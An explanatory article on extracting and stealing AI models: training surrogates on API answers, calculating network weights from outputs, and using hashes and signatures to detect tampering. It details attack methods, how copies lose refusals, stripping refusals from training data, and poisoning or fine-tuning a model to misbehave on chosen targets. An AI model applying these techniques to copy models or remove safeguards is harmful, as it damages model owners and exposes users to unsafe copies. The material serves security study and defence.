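# Model extraction and weight theft: attacks, tests and weight integrity checks

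## What can be copied, stolen or altered

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs its task well. Weights cost a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy, so companies that sell access to their best models usually keep the weights on their own servers, where customers can send questions and receive answers. Three risks remain. A customer can collect the answers and train an imitation on them, which is one form of model extraction. An intruder or an employee can copy the files that hold the weights. Someone who gains write access can alter the weights, so that the company serves a model it never tested.

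### Weights, weight files and APIs

Most current models are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer does a calculation on the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write this calculation as f(a) = g(Aa + B), where a is the list of incoming numbers, A is a table of weights, B is a list of offsets called biases, and g is a fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training changes A and B but not g. The word "weights" commonly covers the biases too. In a 2024 report on securing AI models, the research organisation RAND uses it for every number that a model learns in training.

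Saving a model means writing those numbers to files, and running it means loading the files into a server's memory. The files for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, reach terabytes. According to RAND, this size offers some protection because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. The architecture, meaning the layout of the layers, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

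A customer normally reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts an input from the customer's software and returns an output without sending the weight files. How much an outsider can learn about the model depends on what the provider chooses to include in the output.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For one photograph, its last layer produces three raw scores, called logits, of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns each logit z into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The API may return the logits, all the probabilities, only the highest few, the winning class with its probability, or only the label "cat". Jagielski and colleagues list these five levels of access and expect attacks to become more effective as access widens, because wider access reveals more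 about the logits. Probabilities reveal less than the logits themselves, since logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0. A label alone (hard-label access) reveals only which logit is largest, since any three logits with the first one largest yield "cat".

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Most users see only the resulting text. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create chat completion* describes an API that returns text by default and, on request, the log probabilities of the tokens in the answer, though not every model supports every setting. Reasoning models also produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer. OpenAI bills customers for the tokens in that trace but does not return its text.

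### Three events and their traces

In ordinary model extraction, the attacker needs only a customer's access. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) formalise the attack in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. The attacker sends inputs to the victim model, up to a query budget, and records each input with the victim's answer. The attacker then trains a second model, the surrogate, which has its own weights, to minimise the total discrepancy between its answers and the recorded ones.

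Extraction can also mean calculating the victim model's weights from its outputs. Zhao and colleagues consider full recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though attackers can recover some of the weights.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the technique itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but it accuses three competitors of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission.

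Weight theft means taking the saved model file itself. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on privacy in machine learning, classes this as direct theft rather than extraction, as most security people would. The thief has an exact copy, so there is no training to do and no loss of quality.

An attacker can alter a model without copying it. Someone who can write to the storage, or to the memory of a running server, can change some of the model's weights. An attacker can also train the model further on harmful examples and replace the approved version with the result. RAND's report on theft excludes this problem, which security engineers call integrity. The separation is sensible because the evidence for theft and the evidence for alteration are found in different places.

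| Event | What the attacker gains | Where the trace appears | Digest of the owner's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surrogate trains on the victim's answers | An imitation with its own weights | Query traffic | Unchanged |
| Someone copies the weight files | The model itself | Access and network records | Unchanged |
| Someone alters the weights | Influence over what the model does | A changed digest | Changed |

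The digest in the last column comes from a hash function, which turns a file of almost any size into a short value of fixed length. If the file changes, the digest almost certainly changes too. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US federal specification for such functions, specifies digests of 160 to 512 bits. It calls the functions secure because it is infeasible to find a file that matches a given digest, or two files with the same digest. An owner can therefore recompute the digest of a terabyte of weights to check whether even a single bit has changed.

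Hashing a weight file detects tampering but not theft. The digest depends only on the file's contents, which copying doesn't change, so an owner who recomputes it every hour will get the same value before, during and after a theft. To detect theft, the owner has to check who opened the files and monitor egress, the data leaving the protected network.

If weight files turn up on a stranger's server after a theft, a digest that matches the original's is very strong evidence that they are the same files. A mismatch does not rule out theft, because the thief can change the digest by slightly altering a single weight. A surrogate has different weights, so its digest will not match either.

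Comparing digests can detect only tampering that happens after someone computes the first digest. If an attacker put poisoned examples in the training data, the finished model was corrupt from the start and its digest will not change. An intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the stored digest. To guard against this, developers use a digital signature, a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who approved the data and to detect unauthorised changes, a purpose given in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. In practice, the developer signs a manifest, which lists the files and their digests.

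### Capability, fidelity and functional equivalence

A stolen weight file is an exact copy of the model, but surrogates match the original to varying degrees, so people who report that an extraction "succeeded" may mean different things. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three extraction goals.

Model extraction can have three goals. The easiest is capability, also called task accuracy, which is the probability that the surrogate gives the correct answer to a question drawn from the task, regardless of what the victim would answer. Fidelity is the probability that the surrogate gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong, on inputs drawn from a chosen set, so a faithful copy of a poor model is also poor. Functional equivalence, the most demanding goal, requires the two models to give the same output on every possible input, including inputs that no user would ever send.

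Suppose a victim and a surrogate answer the same 100 questions, each with one correct answer, and both get 80 right. Their capability on this test is equal, but they may give the same answer on only 65 questions, which makes fidelity 65%. This happens, for instance, if both are right on 65, the victim alone is right on 15, the surrogate alone is right on another 15, and both are wrong in different ways on the last 5. With two scores of 80, agreement could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so a benchmark score is a poor measure of how closely one model imitates another.

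Fidelity also depends heavily on the test inputs, so a fidelity figure is nearly meaningless without a description of them. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures, and gave some copies the same starting weights and order of training data as the victim. Agreement with the victim peaked at 93.7% on ordinary test pictures. The same set-up reached 73.6% on pictures altered to provoke mistakes and 65.7% on random noise.

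Two networks can be functionally equivalent without having identical weights. For example, doubling the weights and bias leading into one neuron of a typical network and halving the weights leading out of it does not change what the network computes. An attacker who sees only answers can therefore recover, at best, one of many equivalent networks, and its digest will almost certainly differ from the original's. Equivalence is also very hard to check. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who holds both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Testing a sample of inputs can show that two networks differ, but not that they are equivalent.

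For language models, "the same answer" needs a looser definition, because two good replies seldom match word for word. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in two texts. On their scale, 1 means the texts are identical and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. They ran six published attacks against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, allowed each attack 1,000 queries, and trained surrogates with 8 billion parameters. The Model Leeching attack produced a surrogate that answered 61.05% of test questions correctly, just below the best result, but its fidelity was the lowest of the six at 0.073. QEDKS reached 59.10% and the highest fidelity, 0.349. The likely reason is that Model Leeching keeps only the answer it parses out of each reply, whereas QEDKS trains on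 whole replies, so its surrogate also learns the victim's style.

Every surrogate started as a Llama model that could already answer many such questions, so the capability figures mix what it learned from the victim with what it could do before.

### Why each event matters for safety

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor traffic for abuse, but a copy may have neither protection. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic is an injured party and has a commercial interest in the claim, but some experimental evidence supports it.

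Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used 25,000 of the answers to train a surrogate from Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. This cost about $12. They then sent 50 dangerous requests to each model and used an automated filter to classify the replies. The surrogate gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, Meditron-7B to 66%, and LLaMA-3 before the extra training to 46%.

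The last figure matters most because the surrogate lost caution that its own base model had, as well as failing to inherit the victim's. Some of that loss may have little to do with copying, since earlier work that Jahan and Sun cite showed that small amounts of further training can disrupt refusals. The victim was also lax to begin with, and the test used only 50 prompts on one pair of models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to large commercial systems. A drop in caution is still plausible, because a surrogate whose training data contains no refusals has none to imitate.

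An attacker with a faithful copy can also study it at leisure to find inputs that make it fail, many of which will work against the victim's model too. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on models and data, Wang and Luan (2026) write that a successful extraction can also help an attacker recover training data.

Weight theft leaves the owner with no control over the stolen copy. RAND notes that a thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and needs only the architecture, which may be apparent from the weights, and enough computing power to generate answers. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, and the owner's digests will not show the change because the owner cannot see the altered files. Once a copy circulates,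 no one can recall it. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Altered weights, by contrast, are dangerous because the model stays in service and people go on trusting it. Wang and Luan describe how poisoned training data and harmful fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on chosen targets. A medical model altered in this way might give the wrong dose for a single drug but still pass every general test of medical knowledge. Its users would have no reason to suspect anything, and the developer's safety tests would no longer apply because they were run on the earlier weights.

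## Training a copy on a model's answers

Liu and colleagues divide extraction into four steps. The attacker chooses queries, collects the victim's answers, trains a surrogate on them and evaluates the surrogate. Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Model Leeching*, applied all four steps to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Their queries came from SQuAD, a public set of about 100,000 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They used a fixed template to instruct ChatGPT to give only the exact answer, quote the sentence it came from, and reply "UNSURE" if it could not tell. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50. About a sixth of the requests failed or produced unusable replies, which left 83,335 examples. The researchers trained RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller open model, on 76,130 of these and kept the other 7,205 for evaluation.

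The surrogate gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. It answered correctly 75% of the time, against 74% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy is weak evidence of extraction because small models trained directly on SQuAD's correct answers did about as well. The agreement rate is better evidence, because surrogates matched ChatGPT more often than those models did, by up to 10%, so the surrogates had learned something specific to ChatGPT.

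### The training objective

The simplest way to train a surrogate is to treat each of the victim's answers as the right one and make the surrogate more likely to write it. This is sequence-level distillation, or plain imitation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = −E[log q(y | x)]

where x is a query, y is the victim's answer, q(y | x) is the probability that a surrogate with weights θ would write exactly that answer, and E is the average over all the recorded pairs. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has two tokens, to which the surrogate gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about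 0.33.

The text of an answer shows only the token that the victim picked at each position. If the API also returns probabilities, the attacker can see the alternatives. Suppose the victim gave "safe" 60%, "effective" 30% and "cheap" 10%, and wrote "safe". Training on that text alone pushes the surrogate towards always writing "safe". With the probabilities, the attacker can train it to reproduce the whole 60–30–10 split by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the victim's probability for a token and q is the surrogate's. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes two obstacles: proprietary services may return only text, and the comparison is difficult when the two models split text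 into different tokens.

Chen and colleagues note that a surrogate trained by plain imitation is shown good answers but never learns what to avoid. It is also trained to continue the victim's text but in use must continue its own, so an early mistake can disrupt everything after it.

### From image classifiers to language models

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. Their main attacks recovered the target model's weights or decision rules from its scores. The researchers also showed that an attacker who received only class labels could still train a copy, though less effectively.

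Later work on image classifiers needed less and less knowledge of the victim's data. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz queried victims with pictures unrelated to the victims' training sets, and made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. Truong and colleagues needed no existing pictures for *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021). They trained a second network to generate images on which the victim and the surrogate disagreed. This method took 20 million queries to produce a surrogate with 92% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

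Copying text models turned out to be cheaper. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) studied services built on BERT, a public language model that developers adapt to particular tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For that task, the researchers sent the victim model 67,349 strings of random words, at an estimated cost of $62, and trained their own copy of BERT on the replies. The copy judged real reviews with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the victim model. Using Wikipedia sentences instead of random words raised the copy's accuracy to 91.4%, which fell only to 91.3% when the victim model's probabilities were hidden.

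Nonsense queries were enough because the victim and the surrogate both started from the same public model, BERT, so the surrogate already had BERT's knowledge of English and only had to learn the task. The two models were still far from equivalent. In a question-answering task, a surrogate trained on Wikipedia passages with scrambled questions scored 86.6 out of 100 for agreement with the victim on ordinary questions, but 59.2 on new scrambled ones.

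### Learning from the surrogate's own attempts

Three newer methods, LoRD, GAD and SODA, take their queries from an existing pool, as plain imitation does, but they also use the surrogate's own answers in training.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, modelled LoRD on the last stage of training a commercial chatbot, in which people rate answers and the model learns to prefer the better ones. An attacker has no such ratings, so LoRD estimates them. The surrogate writes two answers to each query. As training pulls it towards the victim's answer, one of the two usually gains more probability than the other, and LoRD counts that one as the better. The core of the loss is

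log[P(y⁻)/P(y⁺)] + clip(log[P(y⁻)/P(v)])

where P is the surrogate's probability for an answer, y⁺ is the better attempt, y⁻ is the worse one, v is the victim's answer, and clip limits the size of the second term. Minimising this makes the surrogate favour its better attempt, and to a limited extent the victim's answer, over its worse attempt. If the better attempt is still too improbable and has gained too little, the victim's answer takes its place.

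Their own experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo as the victim, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the surrogate, and very few queries. They did each training run five times. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 64 queries raised the surrogate's accuracy from 62.2% to 76.0% with plain imitation and to 78.5% with LoRD. The victim scored 82.8%. Training on GPT-3.5's probabilities gave 75.9%, no better than training on its text alone. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, LoRD also needed about 87% fewer queries than imitation to level off on PIQA.

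The translation results were closer. With 16 queries from Czech to English, imitation raised the surrogate's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 0.105 to 0.245. LoRD reached 0.249 and the victim 0.313. LoRD's lead was larger when translating from Finnish, where it scored 0.196 and imitation scored 0.173. Sixteen sentences can't teach a model Czech, so the surrogate must have known much of the language already, and the queries mostly taught it how to respond. The experiment is therefore a good test of how fast a surrogate adapts to a task, but it shows little about how much knowledge the surrogate can take from a victim.

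Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), developed by Ye and colleagues, adds a second network, the discriminator, which scores answers and learns to score the victim's above the surrogate's. The surrogate meanwhile learns, by reinforcement learning, to write answers that score well. Both networks have to keep learning. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the surrogate began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

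The main test used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o marked the surrogates' replies on a scale where 50 means as good as its own. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 52.1, just above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7, while plain imitation took it to 50.6. However, the surrogate was within two points of GPT-5-Chat before any training, and equal marks for ordinary chat are weak evidence of equal ability on hard problems.

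SODA gets a similar effect without a discriminator. Chen and colleagues had the untrained surrogate answer every prompt once and kept those answers as examples of what to avoid. After a short warm-up in which the surrogate imitated the victim's answers, they trained it to make the victim's answer to each prompt more likely relative to its own old one. The loss for each pair is −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), where r⁺ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the victim's answer has become since the warm-up, and r⁻ is the same for the old answer. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the surrogate may drift from its state after the warm-up.

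With the same victim and prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about 4 hours to train instead of 40. Using another model's answers as the bad examples lowered scores by about a point, which supports the idea that a surrogate improves most by training against its own faults. The method relies on the victim's answer nearly always being the better one, and Chen and colleagues expect this to stop holding as surrogates approach the victim's ability. In Liu and colleagues' matched comparison, neither LoRD nor GAD beat plain imitation on average accuracy, so the case for elaborate training is weaker than it appears from these papers.

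### Choosing the next question

QEDKS, from *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), is designed for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's specialism. It trains the surrogate by plain imitation and focuses on choosing what to ask the victim. It starts with open-ended prompts and picks out the technical terms in the replies. For each term, it asks for a definition, the main types, the function, and what the term's referent is part of. The surrogate also answers the queued questions, and QEDKS next sends the victim the question whose answer has the highest perplexity, meaning that its words were the least predictable under the surrogate. When a reply covers several topics, QEDKS asks a follow-up about each.

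Training on GPT-4.1's answers to 500 queries raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 49.0% to 62.0%. The same model reached 58.1% with fixed question-and-answer prompts in the style of Model Leeching.

A later paper, *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026), disputes the value of targeting the surrogate's weak spots. When they reworded 179 medical questions that a surrogate had got wrong, the surrogate answered 129 correctly, so most of the errors reflected the wording and not a gap in knowledge. MapSteal does not use the surrogate while collecting data and has the victim propose new directions along with each answer. It had the best average accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of surrogate and test, though QEDKS won several of the others. Both ways of choosing questions evidently work, and the gap between them is small. On MedQA, with a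 4-billion-parameter surrogate, MapSteal scored 66.7% and QEDKS 65.5%.

### Reasoning traces and grades

A surrogate can learn very little from a correct final answer alone. If the victim multiplies 17 by 23 and returns only "391", the surrogate can fit that example by memorising it. A reasoning trace would also contain 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391. Imitation trains the surrogate on every token, including these steps, which carry over to other multiplications. Li, Yuan and colleagues cite Orca, a 2023 model trained on GPT-4's explanations, as an example of how useful such material is. MapSteal likewise trains on an explanation after each answer. However, an explanation written for the customer may not match the hidden trace, and a surrogate will imitate the errors in either.

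An answer from the victim gives the attacker one good reply, which may be nothing like what the surrogate would write. If the victim instead grades eight of the surrogate's replies, the attacker learns which of the surrogate's own tendencies to strengthen and which to suppress. GAD uses a discriminator, and LoRD uses comparisons, to estimate such grades from the victim's ordinary answers. Other methods get grades directly from the victim. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a follow-up to GAD, describes two of them: OVD, which trains on scores the victim gives in words, and ROPD, which draws up a marking scheme for each prompt.

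QEDKS trains the surrogate on corrections that include reasons. When the surrogate's answer differs too much from the victim's, QEDKS prompts the victim model for an explanation of the mistake, then adds the explanation and the corrected answer to the training data. For example, if the surrogate has called anaphylaxis a chronic condition, the explanation describes what it really is. Removing the feedback component lowered the score on the medical benchmark MedQA from 62.0% to 58.9%, but the loss on a test about US monetary policy was only 0.1 points. That component also guides the choice of questions, so the drop on MedQA can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

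### What the surrogate does not acquire

A surrogate learns from the victim's answers to a set of questions, and a small surrogate may not have the capacity to learn everything in them. The QEDKS surrogate scored 62.0% on MedQA, still far below GPT-4.1's 75.5%, and 43.1% against GPT-4.1's 64.9% on a test of how chemicals act on proteins. Liang and colleagues also found that gaps were hardest to close on tasks that need extra knowledge, such as translation.

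A copy can share the original model's weaknesses as well as its skills. Birch and colleagues added false but plausible sentences to SQuAD passages to provoke wrong answers, and used their copy of ChatGPT to find the most effective ones. Choosing sentences this way raised the attack's success rate against ChatGPT itself by 11%.

Whether a surrogate inherits the original model's safeguards depends first on where they are. Request filters and systems that monitor accounts for abuse run on the provider's servers, outside the model, so the surrogate cannot learn them by imitation. It can learn to refuse if the attacker's queries provoke refusals, because those refusals are among the answers it trains on.

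Two measurements from 2025 fit this account. The medical surrogate that Jahan and Sun trained on answers to harmless questions became less cautious than its base model. Liang and colleagues instead trained a surrogate on the victim's replies to prompts from two safety datasets. On one dataset, an automatic rating of the surrogate's toxicity fell from about 14 to 8.3 with plain imitation and to 6.5 with LoRD. On the other, it fell from 7.9 to 4.9 and 3.6 respectively, although profanity rose slightly with LoRD.

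The two results are not directly comparable, because Jahan and Sun counted unsafe answers while Liang and colleagues rated offensive language. Polite, accurate instructions for making a poison would pass the toxicity test. Liang and colleagues therefore showed that a surrogate can learn to avoid offensive language as the victim does, but not that it will refuse the same requests. An attacker who wants a compliant model can also delete every refusal from the victim's answers before training on them.

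## Calculating a model's weights from its answers

Training a surrogate produces an approximation of the victim model, but with some models an attacker can calculate the victim's weights. Each answer comes from a formula whose only unknowns are the weights, so every query gives the attacker an equation. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for the weights.

### Solving equations

The simplest case is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from d input numbers. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and a bias, and turns the total into a probability:

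p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of their products and b is the bias. An attacker who sees p can calculate w·x + b, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the bias and sends three queries.

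| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b = −0.498 |

The first equation gives the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The small errors arise because the probabilities have only three decimal places. Asking about (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) instead would reveal only the bias and the sum of the two weights.

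In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on a range of datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service at the time. The copies chose the same class as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries, and therefore the cost, depends on the number of input features and not on the amount of training data.

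A decision tree sorts inputs into groups through a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds some threshold, so it has no such formula to invert. The researchers used the confidence score in each answer to identify which group the input fell into. They then varied one input at a time and noted where the score changed, which revealed the tests. Copying a credit-scoring tree on BigML took 1,150 queries.

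In a neural network with a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear, so the researchers had to find the weights by adjusting them gradually, much as in ordinary training. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown weights, they used 11,125 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on 99.99% of random inputs. This kind of search can get stuck on weights that do not quite reproduce the original's behaviour.

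### Activation boundaries

Attacks that exactly recover larger networks exploit the fixed function that each neuron applies to its total. In many networks this is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network behaves like a linear formula, and an outsider can measure its slopes by changing an input slightly and seeing how much the output changes. When a neuron switches, the slopes change abruptly. The inputs at which a neuron's total is exactly zero form its activation boundary.

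Suppose a hidden neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and the network multiplies its output by 3. The neuron contributes nothing when it is off, but when it is on it adds 6 to the network's slope in the x₁ direction and −3 in the x₂ direction. An attacker who measures the slopes on both sides of the boundary between off and on finds changes of 6 and −3, which are in the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 and −1. This ratio is the neuron's direction. The attacker doesn't need the scale, because the next layer's weights can make up for it. Any point on the boundary then gives the bias, because the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero there.

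The sign is harder to determine. If the slope rises by 6, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 may have switched on and added 6, or a neuron with weights −2 and 1 may have switched off and stopped subtracting 6. Both neurons have the same boundary but are active on opposite sides of it.

Jagielski and colleagues had already used slope changes to copy networks with one hidden layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the idea to deeper networks. They compared finding the weights to finding a cipher's secret key, where an attacker chooses the messages and reads the encrypted versions to try to work out the key.

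The attacker searches along random lines through the space of inputs for points where the slope of the model's output changes, and calculates a direction at each. For points that belong to neurons in deeper layers, the calculation gives a wrong result that differs each time, so the attacker keeps only the directions that recur. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker looks for an input change that raises or lowers that neuron's total without changing the rest of its layer. If the output does not change, the neuron is off on that side.

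Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can compute what the second layer receives for any input and repeat the process. This gets harder with depth for two reasons. At any given point, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, and their zero outputs hide the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several points. Errors also build up. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to ruin the third. The researchers fixed this by adding a step that doubles the number of accurate digits in each layer.

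Carlini and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output was within 0.00000003 of the original's for every permitted input. But the classifier had only one hidden layer, and the deepest network they copied had three hidden layers and 1,110 weights.

The attack also needs an unusual amount of access. The attacker must know the architecture, be able to send any numbers as input, and receive raw outputs calculated to 64-bit precision, which is about 16 significant digits. The neurons must use ReLU or another function made of straight-line segments.

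### Signs and depth

The 2020 method for finding signs works only if the attacker can control each neuron's total separately, which usually requires every layer to be no wider than the one before. Otherwise the attacker has to guess the signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, far too many to try.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle. Its main method starts at a point on a neuron's boundary and moves the input slightly to each side. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron passes the change along. The attacker repeats this at many points and takes a vote on the sign. The running time is polynomial, which means it grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with every extra neuron. In the seventh of eight hidden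 layers of an image classifier, votes from 200 points per neuron gave the right sign for 253 of 256 neurons, taking about four minutes per neuron. The three wrong signs all had low confidence.

That test assumed the attacker already had the neurons' directions. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), nobody had recovered directions in networks of more than three layers. In deeper networks, the equations often leave some weights undetermined, and points that belong to a later layer can be mistaken for points in the layer under attack. The paper proposes remedies for both problems. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit it with extending practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight, still with access to the raw outputs.

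### Working from labels alone

Many classifiers return only a label, which does not change when a neuron switches on or off unless the input lies on the border between two classes. A label from a ten-class model also carries at most 3.3 bits, far less than ten logits. Until 2024, the best attack using only labels ("hard-label" access) worked on networks with no more than four hidden neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how to detect the switches indirectly. The attack follows the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest logit. An attacker can find a point on it by starting with two inputs, one labelled "dog" and the other "car", and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The surface is flat as long as no neuron switches and usually bends where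 it meets a neuron's activation boundary.

When a model takes three input numbers, its decision boundary looks like a folded sheet of paper. Two flat pieces meet in a straight crease, which lies in the activation boundary of the neuron that caused it. Many planes pass through a single crease, but an attacker who finds two different creases made by the same first-layer neuron can work out the tilt of its activation boundary, because only one plane contains both. That tilt gives the neuron's direction. The same geometry works with thousands of inputs, and in deeper layers once the attacker has the weights of the earlier ones, though it may take more creases.

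To find the sign, the attacker moves away from the crease along each side of the decision boundary until a neuron in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the first neuron is on, because that neuron affects the layers after it. The attacker again takes a vote over many creases.

The researchers reported recovering 935,370 weights from a network with four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. In theory, both the number of queries and the running time are polynomial. An outsider could not have run the demonstration, because the program read the victim network's internal values to measure the tilts and see which neurons had switched.

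It also skipped the work of sorting creases by neuron. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) quote the original paper's admission that comparing a million creases with one another would take weeks. They estimate that the original method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for just 100,000 creases from the first layer of the same network. Their alternative estimates a direction from each crease separately and then compares the directions. This took about six hours, although they too used the victim's internal values to find the creases. Using labels alone, they recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, with about 2 billion queries.

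The vote on signs is also weak in deep layers. In tests on a network with eight hidden layers, Tang and colleagues found that only 52% to 57% of the individual votes were correct, little better than chance. Some of the wrong signs had high confidence, so correcting them could require trying 2⁵² combinations. Their method recovered all 512 signs in this network, but they gave it the correct directions and the weights of all earlier layers.

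### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial running time assumes that the attacker can make every neuron switch between on and off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that this assumption becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. If a neuron is on for a fraction p of random inputs, the chance that it is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other is 2p(1 − p). If a neuron is off for only one in a million inputs, an attacker would need about half a million pairs to find one where the neuron is on for one input and off for the other.

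The experiments used 20-layer networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In each layer, the chance of switching for the neuron that was hardest to switch fell roughly exponentially with depth. The number of creases found for a neuron was proportional to its chance of switching. An attacker who needs every neuron to switch may therefore need a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, and will never succeed with a neuron that is always on.

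Missing a neuron that is always off does not harm the attack, because that neuron contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on affects everything after it, so missing even one puts an error in the next layer's calculations that more precise arithmetic cannot remove.

Ito and colleagues also propose a solution called cross-layer extraction. ReLU never sets the output of an always-on neuron to zero, so the neuron is a linear formula that the attacker can merge with the next layer. For example, if the neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and the next layer multiplies this by 3, the next layer in effect receives 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5. The attacker can work out this combined contribution from the next layer's activation boundaries, which are easier to find. The result may not contain the original weights, but it gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on.

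The objection rests on experiments with one kind of network and two simple datasets, so it does not show that every deep network has such neurons. The same researchers attacked smaller networks a year later and found no neurons that were always on. The objection still undermines the claim that the 2024 attack runs in polynomial time on trained networks in general.

### A complete extraction from labels

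In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo carried out every step on trained networks without looking inside them. An updated version of the 2024 paper had already done this for an artificial network, but the network's designers had chosen its weights to make the signs easy to find.

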